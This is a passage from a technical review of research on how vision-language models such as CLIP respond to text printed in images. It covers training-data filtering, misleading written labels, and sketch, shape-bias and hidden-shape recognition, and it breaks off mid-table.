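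In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) took a much smaller sample of 500 random LAION image-caption pairs and sorted them by hand according to what in the image matched the caption.

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The scene or object, in an image without text | 46.7% |
| The scene or object, in an image with unrelated text | 9.8% |
| Both the scene or object and the text | 19.1% |
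| Only the text | 20.7% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

About half of these images contain text, which is close to Lin and colleagues' automatic count. The fourth row is the most important because it covers the pairs that can teach a model little except reading. These make up about a fifth of the pairs and include many book covers.

### Painting out the words

Lin and colleagues tested how much printed words contribute to CLIP's match score, which is the cosine between the embeddings of an image and its caption. They erased the words by filling in the areas of text with colours from the surrounding picture. Erasing any part of a picture damages it, so for comparison they also painted out areas of the same image in the shape of text from other images.

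| Image | Average match score |
|---|---|
| Images without text | 0.322 |
| Images with text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Random areas painted out instead | 0.326 |
| Only the words shared with the caption painted out | 0.299 |
| Random areas of that kind painted out instead | 0.334 |

Painting out all the text lowered the score by 0.039, while painting out random areas lowered it by 0.010. The difference, 0.029, is a better estimate of what the words contribute. The same calculation for only the words shared with the caption gives about 0.035, even though a smaller area was painted out. This suggests that the score depends mainly on the repeated words, not on lettering in general. A difference of this size can decide the answer, as in the example of the clock and the taxi.

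Some images matched their captions better after the text was removed, for instance when it was a watermark or the name "EMILY" on a bag. Words probably contribute less, on average, to the match scores of ordinary web images than to those in LAION, because LAION contains only pairs that had already scored high with the words visible.

### How one CLIP model selects the data for the next

In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe building the collection that includes LAION-2B from images and their alternative text in a public archive of the web. Web pages provide alternative text for people who cannot see the image. The researchers used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each image matched its text, then discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90% of the roughly 50 billion pairs.

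Others selected data in much the same way. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists a minimum score of 0.3 for LAION-400M, while DataComp kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. Researchers then trained new CLIP models on the pairs that an older one had scored highly. If the older model gives higher scores to captions that repeat printed words, more of the new model's training data teaches it to read.

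Lin and colleagues tested whether high scores identify good training data. They chose sets of 3 million pairs according to how far the match score fell when they painted out the text in the images, then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on each set.

| Fall in match score without the text | Average score with the text | ImageNet accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the score rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
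| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

The sets with the highest match scores produced the worst classifiers, so choosing these pairs by score alone would select the wrong ones.

Selecting by match score still helps with raw web data because it removes captions unrelated to their images. Maini and colleagues report that filtering a pool of 128 million DataComp pairs this way raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. But when they applied a stricter threshold to 64 million LAION pairs, which had already passed such a filter, accuracy fell from 26.3% to 25.7%. A moderate threshold seems to remove mostly bad captions, while a stricter one also selects for printed words.

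For comparison, Lin and colleagues examined CC12M, a collection whose makers selected image-caption pairs by rules instead of with CLIP. Text appears in 37% of its images, and 6.2% of its caption words exactly match words in the image, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B. A ResNet-50 trained on 3 million CC12M images with text also scored higher on ImageNet (16.1%) than one trained on LAION images with text (7.1%). These results support the idea that selection by CLIP increases the number of parrot captions, but they do not prove it, because CC12M's rules may have excluded such captions for other reasons.

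To measure how strongly models respond to printed words, Lin and colleagues also printed common words on blank backgrounds and calculated the match score between each image and its word. The average was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP trained on LAION-2B, as one would expect if using CLIP to select training data strengthens reading. This comparison is rough because the typical range of match scores can differ between models.

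OpenAI's original CLIP could read, even though no earlier CLIP existed to select its training data. A model trained on 1.28 billion unselected DataComp pairs also scored 0.338 on the printed words. The web evidently contains enough parrot captions to teach models to read without selection by an earlier CLIP, though such selection increases the share of these captions.

### Training with and without images that contain text

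To measure the effect of text in the training data, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on three sets of 12 million LAION pairs.

| Training images | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, transformer | Average of 38 tasks, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None with text | 40.9% | 37.0% | 37.2% |
| Random selection | 36.0% | 31.4% | 35.4% |
| Only images with text | 12.9% | 12.9% | 21.8% |

The models trained only on images with text responded most strongly to printed words, but they were far worse at recognising objects. Training only on images without text raised ImageNet accuracy by about 5 points compared with training on a random selection of images, but it raised the average over 38 tasks by less than 2. Some of those tasks require reading. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, for example, models with more training in reading tended to do better.

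Captions that repeated the text in images lowered accuracy more than the text itself did. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs, Lin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images that contained text but whose captions repeated none of it exactly. The model scored 19.3% on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% from training on a random selection. When the captions consisted entirely of words in the image, accuracy was 1.2%.

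These sets also differ in what they show. Book covers and posters probably contain fewer dogs and teapots than other web pictures, which could lower ImageNet accuracy for reasons unrelated to reading. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own images. They used the captioned photographs in ImageNet-Captions to create the following kinds of pairs, added them to a training set, and measured how accuracy on ten ImageNet classes changed per million added pairs.

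| Added pairs | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photograph with its caption | +0.23 |
| The same, with unrelated words printed on the photograph | +0.24 |
| The same, with the photograph's own title printed on it | +0.27 |
| Caption with an unrelated picture | −0.80 |
| Caption with an unrelated picture that has the title printed on it | −0.89 |

Printed words did no harm when the object was also visible, but a pair in which they were the only connection to the caption was as harmful as one with a wrong caption. Maini and colleagues noticed that the training set had to include some such pairs, because otherwise the model easily ignored the printed words. The experiment was small, starting with 180,000 photographs, but it suggests that a model learns to use printed words mainly when nothing else in the image matches the caption.

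The best evidence that training data determines how far a written label can mislead a model comes from *Less is More*, a 2023 paper from Apple. Cao, Zhang and colleagues trained CLIP models for the same number of steps on different versions of a collection of 1.1 billion image-caption pairs. They then wrote a wrong class name at a random position on each ImageNet validation image, using the class that OpenAI's CLIP most often confused with the right one.

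| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet with wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All pairs, with text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion pairs, no images with text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Training without the images that contained text reduced the drop caused by wrong names from 33 points to 2 and improved accuracy on unaltered images. The random selection of the same size shows that having fewer pairs did not cause this. Blurring helped much less, possibly because the text detector misses some words. If it finds only one of two words in an image, blurring leaves the other in the training data, whereas removing the image removes both.

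Accuracy on images with wrong names added rose similarly in a larger model, from 41.5% to 74.6%. Its accuracy on unaltered images improved by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.1 for the smaller model. Westerhoff and colleagues later found that training data also influences how susceptible models are to the real handwritten notes in their photographs.

### When the ability appears

Two years later, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, followed CLIP models during training on DataComp. At 32 points in each run, they gave the model pictures of 3,000 written captions and tested whether it could find the matching text among all 3,000. Accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily from the start, but the models could hardly read until they had trained on about 200 million image-text pairs, after which their reading improved abruptly. Among 114 public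 models of various designs, reading also appeared at an ImageNet accuracy of around 40%.

Park and colleagues suggest that models in contrastive training learn the general content of a picture before they learn its letters. The sudden rise may partly come from the test, which gives no credit for ranking the right caption second. Lin and colleagues argue that models learn to read from parrot captions, rather than simply through enough training. The two findings are compatible, because parrot captions may be what teaches a model to read, while the amount of training determines when it can.

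The models were much worse at matching printed captions with pictures. Given an image of a sentence such as "Person standing in the library by the books", they found the same sentence as text over 70% of the time, but found the picture of that scene only about 10% of the time, or 20% for a larger model. So they had mostly learned to match lettering with the same words in a caption, which agrees with Lemesle and colleagues' finding that CLIP represents the word "dog" differently from a picture of a dog.

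### Reading against seeing

Removing text from the training data also removes the ability to read, which a model may need to identify the medicine in a box or where a bus is going. Lin and colleagues measured this loss with BLIP, a vision-language model that can match images with text and write captions and answers. They trained it on different sets of 3 million image-text pairs and then fine-tuned it for each task. Of the four tasks in the table, two use ordinary photographs and two require reading.

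| Training pairs | Questions about photographs | Finding a photograph from its caption | Questions about text in images | Finding an image with text from its caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 71.1% | 48.9% | 15.4% | 56.3% |
| No images with text | 71.2% | 50.0% | 13.7% | 31.8% |
| Only images with text | 68.9% | 42.9% | 19.1% | 70.1% |
| Images with text that the caption does not repeat | 71.1% | 49.6% | 14.0% | 38.1% |

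Compared with selecting images at random, leaving out images with text raised scores on the ordinary tasks by about a point or less, but lowered scores on the reading tasks by up to 25 points. For BLIP, the gain isn't worth the loss unless the user doesn't need the model to read or wants protection from misleading labels.

The last row is the most direct evidence for the role of parrot captions. Every image in that set contained text, but BLIP read only slightly better than when it had trained on images without text. The model seems to have needed captions that repeated the words in the images. The slight advantage may come from captions that did repeat them, since those pairs could still enter the set if the text-recognition program misread the words.

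When Lin and colleagues trained BLIP on the pairs whose match scores depended most on the text, it did worse at both kinds of task, including reading, than with a less extreme selection. They conclude that developers who want both abilities need to mix the data carefully. Cao and colleagues instead suggest using a dedicated text-recognition program alongside a model that ignores text.

### A model trained on 100 million pairs without text

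Lin and colleagues also built a less biased training set from LAION-2B. They removed every image with detected text, then kept pairs with a match score above 0.3 and a high score from a program that rates how attractive a picture is. Removing duplicates left 107 million pairs. The CLIP model they trained on these pairs scored 0.163 on the test with words on blank backgrounds, about half the score of OpenAI's CLIP.

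| Model | Training pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' model | 107 million, without text | 52.6% | 44.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million | 63.3% | 52.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 2 billion | 66.6% | 56.5% |
| DataComp model | 1.28 billion, unselected | 45.9% | 43.7% |

The 10.7-point gap to OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet can't be attributed to removing text alone, because the new model was trained on about a quarter as many pairs, and a smaller collection lowers accuracy by itself. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), a CLIP model trained on 80 million LAION pairs averaged 38.1% over 35 tasks, compared with 41.5% for the same design trained on 400 million, although both processed the same number of examples in total.

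Lin and colleagues' model beat the DataComp model with a twelfth of the data, but this comparison is also unfair because the DataComp model learned from unselected pairs. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the pool as a benchmark for choosing training data, reports 55.3% on ImageNet after selecting 130 million pairs using LAION's method, with text left in. This is slightly better than Lin and colleagues' model on a set of similar size, but the training may have differed in other ways.

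The 107-million-pair model shows that a CLIP model can classify objects reasonably well with little ability to read. But Lin and colleagues changed the size of the collection, the attractiveness of the pictures and the number of duplicates at the same time as they removed text, so their results don't show whether removing text helps or hurts accuracy. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, which is a better test of that question, removing text raised accuracy.

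### T-MARS: masking the text before scoring

Removing every image with text also discards useful pictures. If a photo shows a wine bottle with "vintage" on its label and the caption is "vintage wine", a model can still learn from the photo what a wine bottle looks like. Maini and colleagues designed T-MARS (Text Masking and Re-Scoring) to keep such images and remove those in which only the printed words match the caption.

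A detection program first finds the areas that contain text. It does not need to read them, which makes it about ten times cheaper than the text recognition that Radenovic and colleagues used. T-MARS then fills each area with the average colour of the pixels around it, and an existing CLIP model scores the masked image against the original caption:

sₖ = cosine(image embedding of m(iₖ), text embedding of tₖ)

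Here iₖ is an image, tₖ is its caption and m is the masking step. T-MARS keeps the half of the pairs with the highest scores. The wine bottle still looks like wine without its label, so its pair has a good chance of being kept. A plain book cover loses almost everything that linked it to its caption. The new model then trains on the original images, with their text intact.

In the researchers' hand-sorted sample of 500 pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 pairs that matched only through text. It was meant to keep the 96 pairs that matched through both text and objects, but it kept only 46 of them, compared with 21 for Radenovic and colleagues' text filter. It also removed 76 of the 234 pairs without text, because their captions matched the images poorly.

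The table gives ImageNet accuracy after training on the selected pairs. Within each pool, all models processed the same number of examples, so models trained on fewer pairs repeated each one more often.

| Pairs kept | LAION, 64 million | DataComp, 128 million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 17.6% |
| Highest match scores, text visible | 25.7% | 27.3% |
| No caption text found in the image | 29.1% | 29.4% |
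| T-MARS | 32.5% | 33.0% |

On DataComp, T-MARS improved accuracy by 5.7 points over ordinary match scores. Combining it with another filter raised accuracy to 33.8% and produced the paper's headline gain of 6.5 points. On the LAION pool, average accuracy on six shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches and other renditions, rose from 23.2% without selection to 27.5%.

Maini and colleagues found that the gain grew steadily each time they doubled the LAION pool, from 2 million to 64 million pairs, and they expect this trend to continue at larger scales. Cao and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, since removing text hardly improved the ordinary accuracy of their larger model, which had trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

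Higher accuracy on ordinary images also does not imply resistance to images with misleading labels. Maini and colleagues used 23 benchmarks, and none of them adds such labels. T-MARS keeps many images whose captions repeat the text printed in them, so the new model can still learn to read. Both approaches require training a new model from scratch, so neither protects the CLIP models that people already use.

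## 2023 to 2026: when words in the image raise accuracy

Reading helped BLIP answer questions about text, and it can also help a model name objects, because many objects have their names printed on them. A café and a pharmacy may occupy identical buildings, so the sign above the door can be the best way to tell them apart.

### Shop signs and bottles

Before CLIP, researchers studied this by combining an image classifier with a separate text-recognition program. They used two sets of ImageNet photographs. Con-Text has 24,255 images of 28 kinds of building and business, such as cafés and pizzerias, and Drink Bottle has 18,488 images of 20 kinds of drink.

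*Integrating Scene Text and Visual Appearance for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) includes a table of average precision for each drink. Average precision is high when the images that a system ranks highest for a class belong to that class.

| | Appearance only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepsi | 98.1 | 76.5 | 98.0 |
| Coca-Cola | 94.8 | 34.1 | 96.1 |
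| Root beer | 64.1 | 54.7 | 80.8 |
| Cream soda | 27.5 | 27.0 | 54.4 |
| Average of all 20 drinks | 65.4 | 45.0 | 74.5 |

Reading the text made no difference for Pepsi, which the classifier already recognised by its appearance, but it doubled the score for cream soda. Text alone scored lower than appearance alone, so the words helped mainly when the picture was ambiguous.

*Multi-Modal Reasoning Graph for Scene-Text Based Fine-Grained Image Classification and Retrieval* (2020) splits the test images by whether they contain text. Its system averaged 86.8 on Con-Text images with text and 74.3 on those without. On Drink Bottle, the scores were 82.8 and 69.2. These gaps may overstate how much the words help, because a close-up that makes a label readable also shows the bottle more clearly.

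For a fairer comparison, the researchers also ran the system on the same test images with and without the recognised words. Adding the words raised the average from 72.9 to 82.5 on Con-Text, but only from 75.0 to 77.5 on Drink Bottle. They think shop signs helped more because they mostly use ordinary words, while the text on bottles is harder to recognise.

Cao and colleagues found that CLIP became more accurate on ImageNet when they removed images with text from its training data. This can be consistent with the gains described above, because most of ImageNet's 1,000 standard classes are animals and objects that rarely have their names on them. A model could improve on those classes and still get worse at telling one soft drink from another.

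### Diagrams, packaging and logos

Labelled diagrams allow a more direct test. AI2D is a set of multiple-choice questions about diagrams, in which letters mark the parts that a question refers to. According to *Molmo and PixMo* (2025), some researchers put these letters in opaque boxes, which hide the printed labels underneath, while others use transparent boxes that leave the labels readable.

*InternVL3* (2025) and its successor, *InternVL3.5* (2025), report both versions for InternVL, a family of openly available generative models. The scores for the first three models come from these two papers, and *InternVL3.5* also introduced the fourth model.

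| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 1 billion parameters | 69.4% | 78.3% | 8.9 |
| InternVL3, 2 billion | 78.7% | 87.4% | 8.7 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 85.2% | 92.6% | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5, 1 billion | 71.1% | 81.8% | 10.7 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, visible labels halved the number of wrong answers. Even without labels, the models answered most questions correctly, perhaps because they recognised the parts or could work out the answer from the rest of the diagram.

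Text on packaging doesn't always help. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), a study of how well vision-language models identify products in photographs of varying quality, found that text panels reduced the odds of a correct answer by 43.5%. If a model would otherwise be right 80% of the time, this would lower its accuracy to about 69%. In one example, models captioned a 12-pack of Sprite Zero as Dr Pepper once and Pepsi three times. All four captions included the word "Zero", so the models may have read part of the packaging and guessed the brand.

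Logos can also make it hard to tell whether a model is reading or guessing, because a model that names the company behind a symbol may just remember which company uses it. *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement* (2025) separates logos made only of lettering from pure symbols and mixtures of the two, and counts how often models report text in logos that have none.

### Painting out the words

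*Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) applies Lin and colleagues' painting-out method to images from EgoTextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in scenes. The researchers used pairs of original and painted-out images to find directions in a model's internal vectors that carry information about text. These directions accounted for a drop of 69.6 percentage points in text reading, compared with 0.1 points for directions found by painting out random areas. These results measure reading, so they do not show how much text helps a model name objects.

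There seems to be no such study of ImageNet-Sketch. Wang and colleagues found its drawings by searching the web for class names, so some may well have the class name written beside the object. A researcher could detect the writing, paint it out and test CLIP again, painting out random areas as a control. Without such a test, we can't tell how many of CLIP's correct answers on sketches come from reading.

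### LoGoPrompt: adding the name of each candidate

*LoGoPrompt* (Shi and Yang, 2023) adds text to images to help CLIP classify them, whereas the signs and labels in the tests above were already in the pictures. Shi and Yang noticed that CLIP gives very high scores to images containing the class name, and they cite Goh and colleagues' discovery of neurons that respond to both an object and its written name.

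Shi and Yang build on CoOp, an earlier technique for adapting CLIP with a few labelled images per class. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from those images and leaves CLIP's two encoders unchanged. Shi and Yang also make a small picture of each class name, with random colours for the letters and background, and paste it over a random part of the photograph.

During training, the program knows the correct class and can paste in the right name. At test time it doesn't, and the name is what it is trying to find. One could add each name in turn and choose the class with the highest score, but every name raises the score of its own class. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a dog 70% for "dog" and 20% for "cat". With "dog" pasted in, "dog" rises to 95%, and with "cat" pasted in, "cat" rises to 97%. The highest score would then be for "cat", perhaps only because CLIP reads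 that word more easily. (These numbers are invented.)

Shi and Yang address this by training on wrong names as well as right ones. Let x be the original photograph, y its correct class, and x[c] the same photograph with the name of class c pasted in. For each photograph, the program picks the five wrong classes, c₁ to c₅, that get the highest probabilities without any added text. It then calculates

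loss = −log( min(p(y | x), p(y | x[y])) / Σₖ max(p(cₖ | x), p(cₖ | x[cₖ])) )

The numerator uses the lower of the two probabilities for the correct class, so the model must learn to recognise the plain photograph without relying on the added name. The denominator uses the higher of the two probabilities for each wrong class, which penalises the model if it answers "cat" when "cat" is pasted on a photograph of a dog.

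In the example, with "cat" as the only wrong class, the fraction is 0.70 / 0.97 and the loss is about 0.33. If training reduces the probability of "cat" on the photograph labelled "cat" to 30%, the loss falls to about −0.85. The name "dog" can still help, because the program does not penalise a correct name for raising the score of the correct class.

At test time, the program first classifies the plain photograph and keeps the five most likely classes. It then makes five copies of the photograph and pastes a different one of those class names into each. It scores each class by the higher of its two probabilities, with and without its name in the image, and picks the class with the highest score. A class that looks nothing like the object is unlikely to reach the shortlist, however easy its name is to read. But if the correct class is not among the five, the method cannot select it. CLIP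 must also process six images instead of one.

### How much LoGoPrompt gains

The table compares LoGoPrompt with CoOp when both learn from 16 labelled images per class and use CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Test set | CoOp | LoGoPrompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.95% | 66.34% | 3.39 |
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 91.83% | 92.98% | 1.15 |
| OxfordPets | 87.01% | 89.40% | 2.39 |
| StanfordCars | 73.36% | 77.01% | 3.65 |
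| Flowers102 | 94.51% | 96.55% | 2.04 |
| Food101 | 74.67% | 78.73% | 4.06 |
| FGVCAircraft | 31.26% | 37.14% | 5.88 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 69.26% | 70.63% | 1.37 |
| DTD (textures) | 63.58% | 67.97% | 4.39 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 83.53% | 85.40% | 1.87 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 75.71% | 77.35% | 1.64 |
| Average | 73.42% | 76.31% | 2.89 |

The average gain was slightly larger with fewer labelled images, at 3.28 points with two images per class and 3.58 with four. The difference was clearest on Flowers102, where LoGoPrompt gained 2.0 points with 16 images per class but an average of 7.9 points across tests with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

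Most of the improvement seems to come from the training method. When Shi and Yang added the pictures of words to the training images, ImageNet accuracy was 63.12%, barely above CoOp's 62.95%. Pasting the correct name onto each training photograph and using an ordinary loss gave 63.54%. The full method, with wrong names and the new loss, reached 66.34%. LoGoPrompt also learns its text vectors differently from CoOp, which may explain part of its advantage.

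In another test, the methods were trained on some classes from each dataset and tested on others. On the new classes, LoGoPrompt averaged 74.24%, almost the same as CLIP without any extra training (74.22%), while CoOp's training lowered the average to 63.22%. Compared with CLIP, LoGoPrompt was 5.4 points more accurate on new classes of satellite images but 4.4 points less accurate on new classes of human actions.

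The benefit was also small for drawings. After training on ImageNet photographs with a larger CLIP model, LoGoPrompt beat CoOp by 3.8 points on ImageNet but by only 1.0 on ImageNet-Sketch (48.99% against 47.99%) and 1.6 on ImageNet-R.

### Product titles printed on photographs

LoGoPrompt adds only names already on the list of classes. Jenq and Shen (2025), in *Turning Adversaries into Allies*, add information about the particular object by printing a product's title across its photograph to help a shopping site find the same product in its catalogue.

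They used three datasets from a large e-commerce platform:

| | Searches | Products in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Sneakers | 1,986 | 139,567 |
| Handbags | 2,000 | 48,075 |
| Basketball trading cards | 1,127 | 400,683 |

Each search starts with a photograph and title, and has one correct match. The program prints the search title and each catalogue title on their own photographs, in the largest lettering that fits. If the product information is too long, a language model shortens it first. The program uses the marked photographs only to calculate embeddings, so shoppers never see them.

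Jenq and Shen tested six image encoders without further training. CLIP, Perception Encoder, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are contrastive models, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without text. The table below shows the percentage of sneaker searches in which the correct product came first. The last two columns show results when the system also adds an embedding of the title from the model's text encoder.

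| | Photograph | Photograph with printed title | Photograph, plus title as text | Photograph with printed title, plus title as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21.9 | 27.9 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Perception Encoder | 52.7 | 71.8 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| SigLIP | 45.5 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 80.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 64.4 | 46.1 |
| DINOv2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | – | – |
| DINOv3 | 16.2 | 17.5 | – | – |

Printing the title on the photographs raised SigLIP's score by almost 30 points over the photographs alone, but only the printed version included the title. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because both include it. There, printing the title still raised the scores of CLIP, Perception Encoder and SigLIP by about 3 points each, averaged over the three kinds of product.

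The small changes for the DINO models suggest that the large gains depend on having learned to connect images with language. Larger lettering also helped, by up to 15 points for SigLIP when the system used only the images.

SigLIP 2 did best with the printed title alone in all three categories. Adding a separate text embedding lowered its accuracy, and Jenq and Shen do not know why. For trading cards, it found the right product in 47.5% of searches with plain photographs, 59.5% with printed titles, and 24.2% when they also added the title as text.

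### When the label is wrong

These gains depend on text from a trustworthy source, such as a shop owner's honest sign, a seller's correct product description, or a researcher's accurate training labels. If the text is wrong, relying on it can lower accuracy.

*A pen mark is all you need* (Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) shows this with microscope slides. Pathologists often write on slides, and a survey of five German institutions found pen marks on 18.1% of their slides. The researchers added correct or misleading handwritten labels to 42 slides and asked three generative models about tumour stage, cancer in lymph nodes and genetic mutations.

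Without labels, the models' average accuracy ranged from 31% to 64% depending on the task. With correct labels, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%. With misleading labels, all three scored 0%. The difficulty of the slides alone does not explain this result, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had identified the mutation correctly in 93% of its attempts on unlabelled slides.

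## 2023 to 2026: sparse drawings, hidden shapes and misleading strokes

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R consist of pictures from the web, most of them finished drawings. People can also recognise an object from a few hurried lines, or from an outline formed by the trees and rocks of a landscape. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether models can do the same.

### ImageNet-Sketch in 2026

In 2026, Huang and colleagues tried to improve CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch with 23 methods of test-time adaptation, which adjust a model or its answers while it works through unlabelled test images. CLIP's ViT-B/16 had scored 46.1% in their retest. Four methods lowered its accuracy. The best, OnZeta, raised it to 52.1% by estimating from the model's answers how common each class is. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 images for every class, so a method that corrects for classes chosen too often may have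 an unusual advantage there.

Even 52.1% is below the 60.2% that OpenAI's largest CLIP model scored in 2021. These results are for a small encoder from 2021, so they don't measure how well newer encoders such as SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder recognise sketches.

### Drawings made in 4 to 32 seconds

Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023), in *SEVA*, varied the amount of detail in sketches by limiting the time people had to draw. They showed each participant a photograph of an object with its name, such as "lion" or "banjo", and asked for a sketch that others would recognise. The 5,563 participants had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per drawing and were told not to include text, arrows or background. They drew about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object. Sketches made in less time had fewer strokes.

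A group of 1,709 people, some of whom had also drawn, then labelled 8,192 of the sketches. They chose from a list of 1,854 names and could give up to five guesses per sketch. The researchers measured how much the answers varied by their entropy:

entropy = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers that gave label k. Entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same and rises as they spread over more labels. A third score shows whether the wrong answers were close in meaning to the right one. This score would be about 0.5 if people picked labels at random.

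| Time to draw | Correct labels | Entropy | Closeness in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.56 | 0.79 |

People did badly even on the 32-second sketches. The list was very long, and 90% of the people who drew the sketches used a mouse or trackpad. The scoring also counts every guess, so when someone offers three labels for a sketch, at most a third of those guesses can be right.

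Mukherjee and colleagues tested 17 vision models, including CLIP. Most of these models cannot compare a picture with words, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's output for the sketches. The results therefore measure how much information about a sketch the output contains, not how well CLIP would name the sketch zero-shot. The classifiers also chose among only 128 names, so their accuracy cannot be compared directly with people's.

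The researchers instead compared patterns of answers. They grouped the sketches by object and time limit, for example all lions drawn in 4 seconds. The groups that were easy for people were also, to some extent, easy for models. With more detail, both people and models became more accurate, their answers varied less, and their mistakes were closer in meaning to the right answer. CLIP was among the most accurate models and among those most similar to people. But no model matched people as closely as people matched one another in accuracy, uncertainty or the meaning of their mistakes.

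Part of this gap may come from the test. People could choose any of 1,726 names that the classifiers never used, which limits how similar the two sets of mistakes could be.

Mukherjee and colleagues also studied drawings by CLIPasso, a program that arranges pen strokes so that CLIP's encoder produces similar vectors for the drawing and a photograph. People recognised these drawings about as often as human sketches with a similar level of detail. When CLIPasso used many strokes, people also gave its drawings and the human sketches similar labels. The labels differed more when it used few strokes, so CLIPasso does not seem to draw the same essential lines as a person drawing quickly.

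### Shape or texture in models that write answers

A quick sketch has almost no texture, so a model has to recognise it by shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested whether generative models rely more on shape or texture. They used images Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018, such as a cat with elephant skin, after removing 80 in which shape and texture belonged to the same class. They asked the models which of 16 options best described each image. In a separate test, they asked for a short description and used a program to find the closest class.

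On the multiple-choice question, the models' shape share, calculated as in the 2018 study, ranged from about 53% to 74%. It averaged 61.6%, compared with 63.9% for descriptions. The shape share is 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, about 60% for a large CLIP model and 96% for people. Burgert and colleagues' objections to these images apply here too, because some of the "texture" includes pieces of shape.

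Gavrikov and colleagues say that generative models use shape more than encoders alone do. Their most direct test compares 11 models with their own image encoders, used zero-shot. Only four had a shape share significantly different from their encoder's:

| Model | Change in shape share | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, 7B | +7.4 points | −14.4 points |
| LLaVA v1.5, 13B | +4.2 points | −3.5 points |
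| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | −3.9 points | −9.9 points |
| Emu2-Chat | −9.5 points | −11.1 points |

Two relied more on shape and two more on texture. Adding a language model can evidently change the preference, but these results do not show that it generally makes a model rely more on shape. Most of the difference from the ResNet-50 was already present in the encoders.

The language model does more than repeat the encoder's choice. The overlap between the images a model got wrong and those its encoder got wrong ranged from 51% to 79%, on a scale where 0% means no more overlap than chance and 100% means complete overlap.

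They also examined the probabilities that three of the models gave to the available answers, and found that nearly all the probability went to a single option. A cat with elephant skin, for example, would be rated almost certainly a cat or almost certainly an elephant. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely options were the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of the images. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder passes on information about both shape and texture, but the language model bases its answer on only one.

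### Changing the preference with a prompt

If the encoder's output contains both shape and texture, the question might determine which one the model uses. Gavrikov and colleagues tried instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." Asking for texture changed the answers more than asking for shape did, perhaps because the models already leaned towards shape.

They then had a language model write new prompts, told it how well each had worked, and let it try again. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the resulting prompts gave shape shares ranging from 49% to 72%, with little effect on accuracy. The search used the test images, so the prompts might work less well on other pictures. Instructions also have a limited effect on people, whose shape share fell only from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape.

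In another test, Gavrikov and colleagues combined the broad light and dark areas of one photograph with the fine detail of another. Of the answers that matched either photograph, 34.5% from InternVL-Chat 1.1 and 52.4% from LLaVA-NeXT 7B matched the one that supplied the broad areas. The best prompts changed these figures by only about 4 points. A model that favours fine detail would probably have difficulty recognising a shape visible only from a distance.

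### Outlines made of scenery

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on hidden shapes. The researchers gave an image generator a black-and-white outline and the name of a scene, such as "ocean" or "medieval village", and the generator arranged the parts of the scene to form the outline. The dataset, IllusionBench, has three parts: everyday objects in 16 classes, the logos of 21 brands, and icons in six broad categories such as "animal".

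The researchers told each model that parts of the background formed a shape and asked it to name the shape in one word, from a list that included both the shapes and the scenes. They used only outlines that the model could name in plain black and white, so it could not fail merely because it didn't know the object. The table gives the percentage of shapes named correctly by people and by five of the 14 models on Hemmat and colleagues' project page.

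| | Objects | Logos | Icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.6% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
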